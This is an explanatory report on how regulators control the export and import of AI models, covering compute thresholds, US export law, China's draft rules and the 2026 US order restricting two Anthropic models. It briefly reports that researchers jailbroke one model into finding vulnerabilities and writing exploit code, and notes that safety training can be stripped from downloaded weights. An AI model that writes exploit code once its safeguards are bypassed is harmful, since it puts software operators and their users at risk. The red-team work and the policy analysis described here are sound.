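# How a national regulator can control the import and export of AI models and set requirements for frontier models and APIs

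## How AI models cross borders and what a regulator can control

Governments use export controls to decide who abroad may obtain or use a capable AI model developed at home. They use import controls, a looser term, to set the conditions on which people at home may use a model developed elsewhere. Both practices are recent. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) traces the American controls from chips to models. The United States tightened exports of advanced chips to China from October 2022 and extended controls to the trained weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025. It dropped the rule on models within months, but in June 2026 it ordered the developer Anthropic to obtain licences before any foreign person could use two of its models. China published a draft of its own model controls in October 2026.

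### Models, weights and APIs

An AI model is a program that works from patterns found in data rather than hand-written instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual design as layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model makes fewer mistakes. For a leading model, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing such a system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

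A trained model is a file. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is roughly the number of its weights. At one byte each, the weights would take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, and a copy works as well as the original. Models cost far more to make than to copy, which is much of why they are hard to control.

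Most people use a model without having a copy of its weights. They send requests through an API (application programming interface) to the provider's servers, which return answers. A shop's customer-service chatbot may well use another company's model this way. A model is "closed-weight" if its developer offers only API access, and "open-weight" if anyone can download the weights.

The model is also only part of the product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Filters that block harmful requests are often part of the surrounding system, so a person who downloads only the model's weights does not get those filters.

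### Five routes abroad

A firm that wants the abilities of a foreign company's frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available, can get them in five ways. The company can send the firm the model's weights privately, publish the weights for everyone, keep them and sell access through an API, or place them on cloud servers abroad and serve customers from there. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.AI already offers its models through American cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services. The firm can also train its own model on chips that it imports or rents.

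| Route | Who can stop it, and when | Reversible afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Private transfer of weights | The developer, or its regulator through a licence, before the file leaves | Hardly: the recipient can promise to delete its copy, but nobody can verify that no other copy exists |
| Public release of weights | The developer, or a regulator with power over publication, before the upload | No |
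| API access | The provider or its regulator, at any time | Yes for future use; the customer keeps the answers it already has |
| Deployment on a foreign cloud | The developer or its regulator before the weights go abroad; the host country while the servers run | Largely, if the developer alone controls the servers; otherwise as with a private transfer |
| A foreign company's own training | The chip seller, the data centre or their regulators, before delivery or during the rental | Rented access can end, but a finished model stays with its owner |

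Publicly released models are the hardest to control. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts a model can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, or shut the model down. Once someone downloads a copy, the developer loses all these powers over it. The new holder can remove the safety training, combine the model with others and pass the result on without the developer's knowledge. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) identifies the platforms that distribute models as the natural place for controls after release. A platform can take a file down, which slows new downloads but does not affect the copies people already have.

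A developer can choose an option between an API and open weights, such as giving access only to vetted researchers, or a staged release in which it widens access step by step and watches what happens. These options allow more time to decide whether to release the weights openly, a step that nobody can reverse.

API access, by contrast, can mostly be withdrawn. Anthropic switched off two models for all users after the June 2026 order and restored international access to one of them on 1 July. But a customer can still use the outputs it has already collected to train another model. This is called distillation, and it gives a weaker model some of the stronger one's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier, since it needs a stronger model to copy from, but it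 does help other developers catch up.

A model hosted on a foreign cloud can look the same to a user as an API, but its weights are stored abroad. If the developer owns the servers and holds the only keys, it can delete the weights. If a local partner runs the servers, the developer has in effect handed over a copy and is relying on a contract. Thieves can also take weights from any server, at home or abroad, and licensing rules do not stop them.

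In the remaining route, no model crosses the border. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American-designed chips but appeared able to rent time on them in data centres elsewhere. Data centres were built in neighbouring countries to supply them. A US rule of November 2026 addresses this practice, but it does not reach beyond training. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. A model trained on rented chips can therefore be released publicly a few months later under another country's law.

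### How export licensing works

Countries created export controls long before AI, for goods such as machine tools and missile parts. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover "dual-use" goods, software and technology, meaning those with both civilian and military applications. In China, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) licenses exports of technologies listed in a national catalogue, which it has added to regularly since 2001, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

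The American procedure shows the general pattern. BIS asks an exporter to work through these questions in order:

1. Do the EAR apply at all? They cover nearly everything in the United States and US-origin items anywhere, but in general they leave out software and information that someone has already published.
2. How does the control list classify the item? Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An unlisted item usually falls into a residual class, EAR99, and most such items need no licence.
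3. Does a general prohibition apply, for example on a particular use or user?
4. Does the destination matter? A chart sets each country against the reasons for control, and an "X" in the box means that the item needs a licence to go there.
5. Who will receive the item, and does that person or company appear on a government screening list?
6. Is there a licence exception whose conditions the export meets?
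7. If the export needs a licence and no exception fits, the exporter applies for one.

An item can be subject to the EAR and still be exported to most of the world without a license. People often confuse whether the EAR covers an item with whether exporting it requires a license.

The control list has more than 3,000 items, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, but an export can need a licence even if the item is not on the list. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and individuals who may receive specified items only under licence. Separate "end-use" controls apply when the exporter knows that an item will help to make, for example, a missile or a chemical weapon. BIS can also send a company an "is-informed" letter saying that a particular export needs a licence, as it did in its June 2026 order to Anthropic. These tools are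 very useful to a regulator facing a new technology because it can use them before anyone has written a definition for the list.

A licence can carry conditions such as named recipients, a permitted use or a duty to report. US law authorises BIS to conduct checks abroad before it grants a licence and after the goods arrive. The statute behind the EAR, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), provides for up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a wilful violation. It also allows civil fines and lets the government revoke licences or bar an offender from exporting. These penalties work as well for models as for hardware, but the checks are less effective for models. An inspector can count the servers in a data centre but cannot verify that a recipient kept no second copy of a file.

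China sorts technology exports into three classes, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Exporters may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence for restricted ones, and may export the rest freely once they have registered the contract. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that China controls dual-use items separately, so a Chinese company may have to check its product against two sets of rules.

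### Export, re-export and deemed export

Everything in such a system hangs on what counts as an export. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, gives these definitions:

- An **export** is an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". Uploading a file to a server in Frankfurt is enough.
- A **re-export** happens when someone sends an item that the EAR cover onward between two foreign countries. If the Frankfurt office forwards the file to a customer in Brazil, US rules still apply.
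- A **deemed export** is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The rules treat it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a conversation in a California office can require a licence.
- An **in-country transfer** is a change of user or use within the same foreign country.

An exporter who knowingly hands over a password, decryption key or other access information that will release controlled technology needs the same authorisation as for the technology itself. Unclassified technology and software are exempt if they are protected by end-to-end encryption that meets set standards and nobody intentionally stores them in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia. A developer might use that exemption to store weights abroad, but it could not run the model there without decrypting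 them.

Sending weights out of the country as a file clearly fits the definition of an export. It is less certain that weights can be the subject of a deemed export, because that definition covers only technology and source code, and a list of trained numbers is not clearly either.

Remote access, the use of a model or of chips over a network, fits export controls worst, since only answers leave the provider's premises. BIS advised for years that a company supplying computing capacity was not exporting, because it was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS took the same view of cloud software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, cited in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The American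 actions of June and November 2026 are both hard to reconcile with that earlier interpretation. Under China's draft, which is closer to it, deploying a covered model abroad would be an export, but answering foreign customers' API calls would not.

So the route which a regulator can most easily reverse in practice is also the one that traditional export law reaches least easily.

### Why import control is a different kind of law

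A model enters a country when someone there downloads its weights, installs it, or starts sending requests to a foreign API. None of this goes through customs. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) provide for licensing of exports and reexports but have no matching procedure for imports. Even for weapons, the United States divides control between the State Department, which regulates exports and temporary imports, and the Attorney General, who controls permanent imports under a separate list.

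A regulator worried about foreign models therefore controls their sale or use, through three kinds of law. **Market-access** rules set conditions a company must meet before offering a model in the country. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission's AI Office supervises providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Dual-use exports are licensed by national authorities in the member states, not by the AI Office. In a **security review**, officials examine a foreign supplier or a particular transaction, and may forbid it or attach conditions. **Procurement** rules determine which models the government itself will buy and run.

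These laws constrain public bodies and companies that want customers, but they have little effect on a private person who downloads an open-weight model at home.

### The regulator's tasks in order

A memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI divides oversight of frontier models into three tasks: tracking and licensing the hardware, tracking and licensing the creation of models, and licensing their spread. It was written while the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI was in force, and the policies it describes have since changed. Its main legal conclusion was that a robust American regime would almost certainly need new legislation, which still seems true given the arguments over remote access.

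For a regulator starting from scratch, the work falls roughly into this order:

1. Define which models are covered, so that a developer can tell whether a given file needs a licence.
2. Secure legal power over each route, including remote access, where older statutes may not reach.
3. Set up licensing for private transfers and foreign deployments, with criteria, conditions and deadlines.
4. Settle the treatment of open weights before a developer publishes them.
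5. Screen models that come from abroad, according to who will use them and for what.
6. Set requirements for developers at home, on testing and on the security of weights, since a licence means little if an outsider can steal the file.
7. Set requirements for API providers, above all on knowing who their customers are.
8. Fit the model rules to the controls on chips and rented computing power.
9. Decide which body holds each power, and who can review or overturn its decisions.

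Governments have not followed this sequence. In June 2026, the United States used its power over API access before it had published any criteria for the models concerned.

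## Deciding which models are covered

When BIS wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, it could name the two models it meant, but a regulator writing a general rule has to describe the models it wants to control, because most of them do not exist yet. A developer has to be able to tell from the description, before sending a file anywhere, whether the file needs a licence.

A regulator can decide which models to cover by the computation used to train them, their number of parameters, their measured capabilities, their rank among the world's models, or the size or spending of their developers. The United States chose computation for ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights that it added to its control list in January 2025. China's draft of October 2026 uses computation, parameters and rank, and covers a model that meets any one of the three tests.

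### Why regulators start with training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Regulators use it as a proxy for risk because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and because it can be measured early in a model's development.

The fullest official argument for using compute as the measure is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that created ECCN 4E091. BIS found general agreement that, for a fixed architecture (the arrangement of a model's layers and connections), performance rises with compute, and it noted that developers set a "compute budget" before training begins. A developer therefore knows months ahead whether its next model will cross the threshold, whereas it can't test for dangerous abilities until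 the model exists. Knowing early lets it plan its security and its licence applications.

The count is also fairly hard to fake, because a regulator that knows how many chips a company has, and how long it ran them, can tell whether the company's declared figure is roughly right. For example, a cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, needs about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations.

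BIS set the threshold at 10^26 because controlling models below it would have achieved nothing. Their weights were already on servers around the world, and foreign developers offered comparable models. Government experts expected the next generation to "significantly reduce the barriers" to activities that threaten national security. The threshold is therefore based on a forecast. Nobody had measured a point at which models become dangerous, and BIS said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

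According to ChinaTalk, the same number appears in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, California's law SB 53 and now the Chinese draft. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25.

### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The entry applied to the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". "Parameters" meant any value the model learns in training, which in practice means its weights. "Operations" was harder to define.

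Developers had to count the computation used in pre-training, the long first stage, and in every later stage, including fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model to a task or style). They did not have to count collecting and sorting the training data. They calculated the total from the model's mathematics, regardless of hardware, so they could not lower it by citing peculiarities of their chips.

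A developer might still have stayed under the threshold by training a huge model, keeping it at home, and exporting a small one trained on its outputs. BIS addressed this with a rule on machine-generated data, which applied when more than 10 per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model. The developer then had to add the operations used to generate that data to the new model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all of that model's training operations too. If several unpublished models had supplied the data, the developer added the training operations of only the one that had used the most, and no operation was counted twice.

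This works well when one company owns both models. But a company that distils a rival's model through an API generally does not know how much compute the rival used, so it cannot calculate the total. The notes to the entry give no method for estimating the rival's compute.

Two exclusions narrowed the entry. Under the first, BIS left out any weights that a developer had already published. It also left out models derived from them, unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher.

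The Federal Register gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25 in the introduction to the rule but 2.5 × 10^25 in the entry itself. The entry is the regulation, so its figure applies. The rule also leaves unclear what the 25 per cent is a share of. If it is a share of the derivative's whole training, the fixed figure never matters, because a quarter of anything above 10^26 is more than 2.5 × 10^25. BIS probably meant a share of the published model's original training, since the fixed figure has a purpose only on that reading.

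The other exclusion was meant for closed models no better than what anyone could download. BIS reasoned that nobody would have a motive to divert a closed model if a stronger one was freely available. But the entry sets the threshold by training compute, regardless of how well the closed model performs. It excludes a model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best published model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks.

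That can go wrong in both directions. Suppose that matching the best open model takes 5 × 10^25 operations. An inefficient developer that spent 1.2 × 10^26 operations on a worse model would still need a licence to export it. Now suppose that matching the best open model takes 3 × 10^26 operations. A developer with better, secret methods might need only 2 × 10^26 to train a model that beats every open one, and that model would be exempt.

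The exclusion would probably have made no difference by late 2026. It could exempt a model from control only if matching the best open model took more than 10^26 operations. The largest Chinese training runs, which have produced some of the strongest open models, used about a fifth of that.

No developer ever had to comply with any of this. Compliance was due from 15 May 2025, but that month BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and its head told staff not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. ChinaTalk dates the end of the control to that announcement, but the entry stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS wrote in that rule that the whole framework "has never been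 enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so nobody has tested these definitions in a licensing dispute.

### Working out the numbers

The entry includes a worked formula. When a model processes a piece of training data, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The training procedure then works backwards through the model to adjust the weights, which takes about four more. That makes six operations per parameter per piece of data:

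training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments). BIS derived the formula for a single-layer network, but it is a good approximation for large language models.

The formula needs one adjustment for "mixture-of-experts" models, where N counts only the active parameters. These models pass each token through only a few parts of the network, whereas a "dense" model uses every parameter for every token. The table applies the formula to four invented cases with assumed token counts.

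| Model | Calculation | Total operations | Covered by ECCN 4E091? | At least 2 trillion parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Dense, 500 billion parameters, 40 trillion tokens | 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes, if its weights are unpublished | No |
| B. Mixture-of-experts, 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active, 30 trillion tokens | 6 × (9.5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) | 1.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
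| C. A private, fine-tuned version of model A, with 2 trillion more tokens, after A's developer has published A | 1.2 × 10^26 + 6 × 10^24 | 1.26 × 10^26 | No: excluded as a derivative | No |
| D. Dense, 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens, a fifth of them unpublished output of an unpublished model A | 6.3 × 10^24 + 3 × 10^24 + 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes | No |

Model B is nearly five times the size of model A but used about a seventh of the compute. It would have to train on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. Its dimensions are realistic, since the Chinese company Alibaba has a model called Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, whose name gives its total and active parameters.

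Model C crosses 10^26 because the count includes the original training as well as the fine-tuning, but it is still exempt. The limit for additional training is the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 and a quarter of 1.2 × 10^26, so it is 3 × 10^25. The fine-tuning used only a fifth of that. The company could have trained on up to 10 trillion further tokens before it needed a licence. If model A had stayed closed, the fine-tuned version would have needed a licence from the start.

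The discrepancy in the Federal Register can determine whether a model is covered. For example, if a published model took 8 × 10^25 operations and a private derivative added 2.2 × 10^25, the total is just over 10^26. The derivative is exempt under the entry's limit of 2.5 × 10^25, but not under the introduction's limit of 2 × 10^25.

Model D is the distillation case. Its own training took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about 6 per cent of the threshold. Generating 3 trillion tokens with model A took another 3 × 10^24, at two operations per parameter per token. Model A's entire training also counts, which brings the total for this fairly small model above the threshold. If model A's weights had been public, its training would not have counted and model D would have needed no licence.

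### China's three alternatives

MOFCOM and China's Ministry of Science and Technology published their draft on 16 October 2026 and took comments until 15 November. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), proposes 40 additions to the catalogue of controlled technologies. Of these, 23 concern AI, which the ministries group under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The draft excludes technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source release or academic papers.

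For large models, ChinaTalk sets out three thresholds, any of which is enough:

- at least 10^26 operations in training;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- capability at a "global leading level", which means a place in the world's top ten.

If a model meets one of the thresholds, the draft controls its weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and techniques for speeding up training or use. ECCN 4E091 covered only the weights. The thresholds therefore matter even for a model whose weights anyone can download, since its training code usually remains private.

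The compute threshold currently covers no Chinese model. As of 20 October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs for released Chinese models used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. It estimated that some American models, including xAI's Grok 4, exceed the threshold, but American developers rarely publish their training compute.

The parameter threshold covers four models released since mid-2024: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai have no models above 2 trillion parameters, but each has at least one near or above 1 trillion, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to cross the threshold.

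China had clear reasons to want a test of this kind. Its laboratories are short of chips and often use mixture-of-experts designs, which let them train large models with relatively little compute. Counting operations makes these models look weaker than they are. Parameters are also the easiest thing to verify, because anyone with the model file can count them without trusting the developer's training records.

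But developers choose how many parameters a model has, so a laboratory that wants to avoid licensing can stop at 1.9 trillion. Model A in the table would have taken more compute than any released Chinese model, yet it has only a quarter of the parameters that the test requires. Taken literally, the test also doesn't require any training, so a useless file of 2 trillion random numbers would meet it.

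The top-ten test is the hardest to apply. It relies on public evaluations by "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testing organisations and by large industrial platforms. The rankings may be based on overall performance, specialised abilities, the number of calls from users worldwide, safety, training efficiency, or other qualities. A model may therefore qualify by coming tenth on one narrow measure. The draft does not name a ranking body, and existing ones often disagree, so nobody can draw up a definite list of the models the test covers.

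Some of those measures are odd grounds for an export control. A developer could end up needing a licence because its model is unusually safe, or because a weak model is cheap enough to become widely used. MOFCOM may well want to protect commercially valuable technology as much as dangerous technology, which would make a popular model a sensible target. A regulator worried mainly about weapons or cyberattacks would have no reason to copy these measures.

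Rank still has an advantage, because a top ten always refers to the current leaders, while a fixed number goes out of date as the industry grows. But it makes a model's status depend on what other developers do. A developer could sign a contract to send its weights abroad, then find that it needs a licence because a rival withdrew a model and its own moved from eleventh place to tenth. A workable rule would name one ranking and use each model's position on a set date, such as the day the exporter signs the contract.

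Agents and training data have entries of their own, so a Chinese exporter whose model falls below all three thresholds must still check whether those entries apply. An agent is a system that uses a model to plan and carry out a task over many steps, for example by browsing the web or running code. Much of its value may lie in the software around the model, and that software can work with a model below the thresholds. A foreign developer that obtained training data could use it to build a model. ChinaTalk classes the control on training data as mainly protecting state security, and places the one on agents between security and the protection of intellectual property.

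### Does compute measure danger?

Critics say compute thresholds measure the wrong thing. A regulator cares whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a power company's network, and the amount of computation used to train it is at best loosely related to that.

Much of the evidence for this criticism is in the American rule itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security claimed a link between compute and performance only for a fixed architecture, but architectures have changed, as the mixture-of-experts models show. It also observed that developers of closed models had found private methods for getting more ability from the same compute. If that is right, two models trained with the same amount of compute may differ greatly in ability. As such methods spread, developers can also reach a given level of ability with less compute, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold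 become more capable each year.

A threshold of 10^26 also misses narrow scientific models, because they are usually far smaller than general chatbots. Yet BIS itself warned that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could help non-experts make weapons. The 2023 executive order had set a separate threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but ECCN 4E091 had no equivalent.

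Training compute also does not reflect how much computation a model performs when someone uses it, or which tools it is connected to. Many current models do better on hard problems if they work on them for longer, and connecting a model to search engines or laboratory software adds further abilities.

The main reason to use a compute threshold is that a developer can know how much compute it will use before training ends, and even before it starts. A direct test of danger has to wait until the model is finished or nearly finished, when the weights already exist and someone can steal them. The threshold also spares almost every developer the cost of testing, since very few can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations.

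This is a good argument for using compute as an early warning, but a much weaker one for making it the only ground for requiring a licence, because a developer that wants to export a model can already test it.

A capability test would measure a dangerous ability directly. The regulator names the ability, such as guiding an untrained person through the production of a nerve agent, and sets a test and a passing score. The score depends on how the examiner runs the test, since a model that fails when asked plainly may pass with better instructions, more time or the right tools. A model may also fail only because its developer has trained it to refuse, and a recipient of the weights can remove that training. The examiner therefore has to test models for export with their safeguards off.

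The regulator also has to keep the test questions secret, or developers will train their models to score below the threshold. But developers who can't see the questions can't classify their own models, and most export control relies on exporters classifying their own products. So the government has to run the tests, quickly and with staff who understand both weapons and AI. Public benchmarks, which both ECCN 4E091's exclusion and China's top ten rely on, can't replace these tests because a model can score higher on a general benchmark by getting better at school mathematics without becoming any more dangerous.

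### Regulating the developer instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, rather than individual models. They argue that the important risks arise from a company's conduct as a whole, including how it guards its weights, uses models internally before release, and tests and updates them. If rules apply to individual models, the regulator also has to apply them again whenever a developer revises a model, which may be every few weeks. Spending is easier to audit than capability, and a high spending threshold exempts universities and start-ups.

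This is persuasive for duties that a company performs continuously, such as testing and security, but it fits export licensing less well. An export licence covers a particular item going to a particular recipient, and a regulator can learn little about the item from the size of its developer. Google publishes small models that run on a phone, and a rule based only on its spending would treat them like its most capable models. The test also stops being useful once a model's weights leave the developer. If a small foreign company receives the weights and wants to pass them on, the regulator needs to know what the weights are, whatever the company's budget.

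A spending threshold also misses cheap but capable models, such as those a small laboratory might build by finding a more efficient method or distilling a stronger model. Compute thresholds handle these cases badly too. California's SB 53 combines the two approaches by defining frontier models with the 10^26 compute threshold and reserving its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This spares small firms those duties but does not cover dangerous models below the compute threshold.

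The most defensible export rule would probably use different tests at different stages. Developers would have to notify the regulator before training starts if their planned training compute exceeded a threshold, which would be lower for models trained on biological data. A parameter count could also trigger notification for mixture-of-experts models. Whether a model needs a licence would depend on tests of specific dangerous abilities and on whether a published model already has the same abilities. ECCN 4E091 used compute to approximate this comparison with published models. The regulator would also need the power to name an individual model that all the thresholds had missed, as BIS can through its is-informed letters. That power should have a time limit, because a regulator that can always name the next model has little reason to finish writing the definition.

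## The legal power to restrict foreign access to a model

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence for almost any export that concerns it, but for years it advised that no export takes place when someone abroad sends a question to an American model through an API and receives only text back. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for this kind of use anyway, and no court appears to have ruled on whether it had the power.

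### What leaves the country

The EAR control "items", which are commodities, software and technology. A commodity is a physical thing, so a model has to be software or technology. As Mayer Brown explains, ECRA defines technology as information "necessary" (the EAR use "required") to develop, produce or use some other item. The drawings of a centrifuge qualify because someone can build a centrifuge from them. A regulator that wants to classify a model as technology therefore has to name the item it helps someone to develop, produce or use.

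Weights pass this test fairly easily, since nobody can run the model without them. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) calls them "the actual technology item itself". BIS took the same view in January 2025 when it classified them under ECCN 4E091, where "E" is the control list's letter for technology. But a control on weights doesn't affect the lawyer in Toronto, who never receives them. Inside the United States, it mainly affects the developer's foreign staff, if they can read or copy the weights.

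For other foreign users inside the United States, access to a model can be a deemed export only if it involves a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS read "release" narrowly in a 2016 rule. "Merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. An API customer does not see the model's weights, architecture or source code. The definition of a deemed export also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

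BIS has also answered three companies' questions about remote use. In January 2009 it considered "grid" and "cloud" computing, in which customers store data or run programs on someone else's machines. According to DeButts's (2014) summary, BIS concluded that the service was outside the EAR as long as the provider did not export controlled software or technology.

The 2011 opinion concerned a cloud provider whose foreign network administrator can see controlled technology stored by a customer. BIS said that the provider had made no deemed export, because it was not the exporter. Export Law Blog objected that anyone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology is a deemed exporter, whether or not they export anything else. The objection looks right, and in any case the opinion would not help a model developer much, because the developer's foreign staff handle its own weights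 rather than a customer's.

The November 2014 opinion covers the situation most like an API. A company had asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) about online shops whose customers use all of a program's features in the cloud without ever downloading it. BIS again found no export. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of Photoshop, which a foreign user can use in the cloud exactly as if it were installed at home. All three opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown, and companies relied on them widely.

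Unlike Photoshop, which returns an altered version of the user's own picture, a language model can return technical information that the user did not have, and some of that information may be export-controlled. The 2009 opinion protects only providers that do not export controlled technology, so it was never much help to a provider whose model includes such technology in its answers.

The government could therefore say that any of three things had crossed the border.

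| What crossed the border | Whom a control on it reaches | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Anyone abroad who gets a copy, and foreign staff who can read the file | Ordinary API customers never receive the weights |
| Particular answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who receive those answers | Officials must name the controlled item that each answer helps to make or use |
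| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that remote use is not an export |

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. HSF Kramer (2026) dates the release of Mythos 5 to April, probably confusing it with an earlier Mythos model that Anthropic had held back from wide release.

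The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and sent the letter when that failed, according to *Scoop* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a similar account, saying that the government asked the company to fix the flaw or pull the model, and it refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the episode as a misunderstanding and says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government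 had tested Fable 5 before launch and approved its deployment, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide" or to a foreign person anywhere, according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). He threatened the company with "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply.

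That wording covered destinations as well as people. A Canadian student in Chicago was a foreign person unless she was a lawful permanent resident. An American on holiday in Paris was not a foreign person, but Paris is a destination, so on a literal reading Anthropic needed a licence to serve him too. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

HSF Kramer and Spencer Fane (2026) both say Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, while Anthropic wrote that the order took effect immediately. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but left its other models on.

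A licence requirement for foreigners had therefore cut off Americans as well. Woodward and Rogoyski note that companies and public bodies in allied countries lost access to the models without notice and had no claim under their contracts. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control covering foreign employees might also shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the flaw.

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June in a second letter, this time to Anthropic's chief compute officer. It came two weeks after the first, not one week as Mayer Brown states. He wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The exemption covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5 therefore came back first, although it had fewer safeguards.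 This is understandable because its users were a short list of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, whereas Fable 5 was open to the general public.

On 30 June Lutnick announced on X that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). This removed the licence requirement for both models in full, although S&P Global (2026) describes the outcome as a partial reversal. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend it to other Glasswing partners.

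To get this result, Anthropic trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. By the company's own figures, it blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The order ended through talks between the company and officials, who first changed the licence requirement and then dropped it. They did not rely on a published licensing policy with criteria that other developers could read.

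### What an is-informed letter is for

Commerce has long sent is-informed letters to makers of chips and chipmaking equipment, telling them they need a licence to supply particular customers in China. The letters are private and often come before a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). They take effect immediately, without a public comment period.

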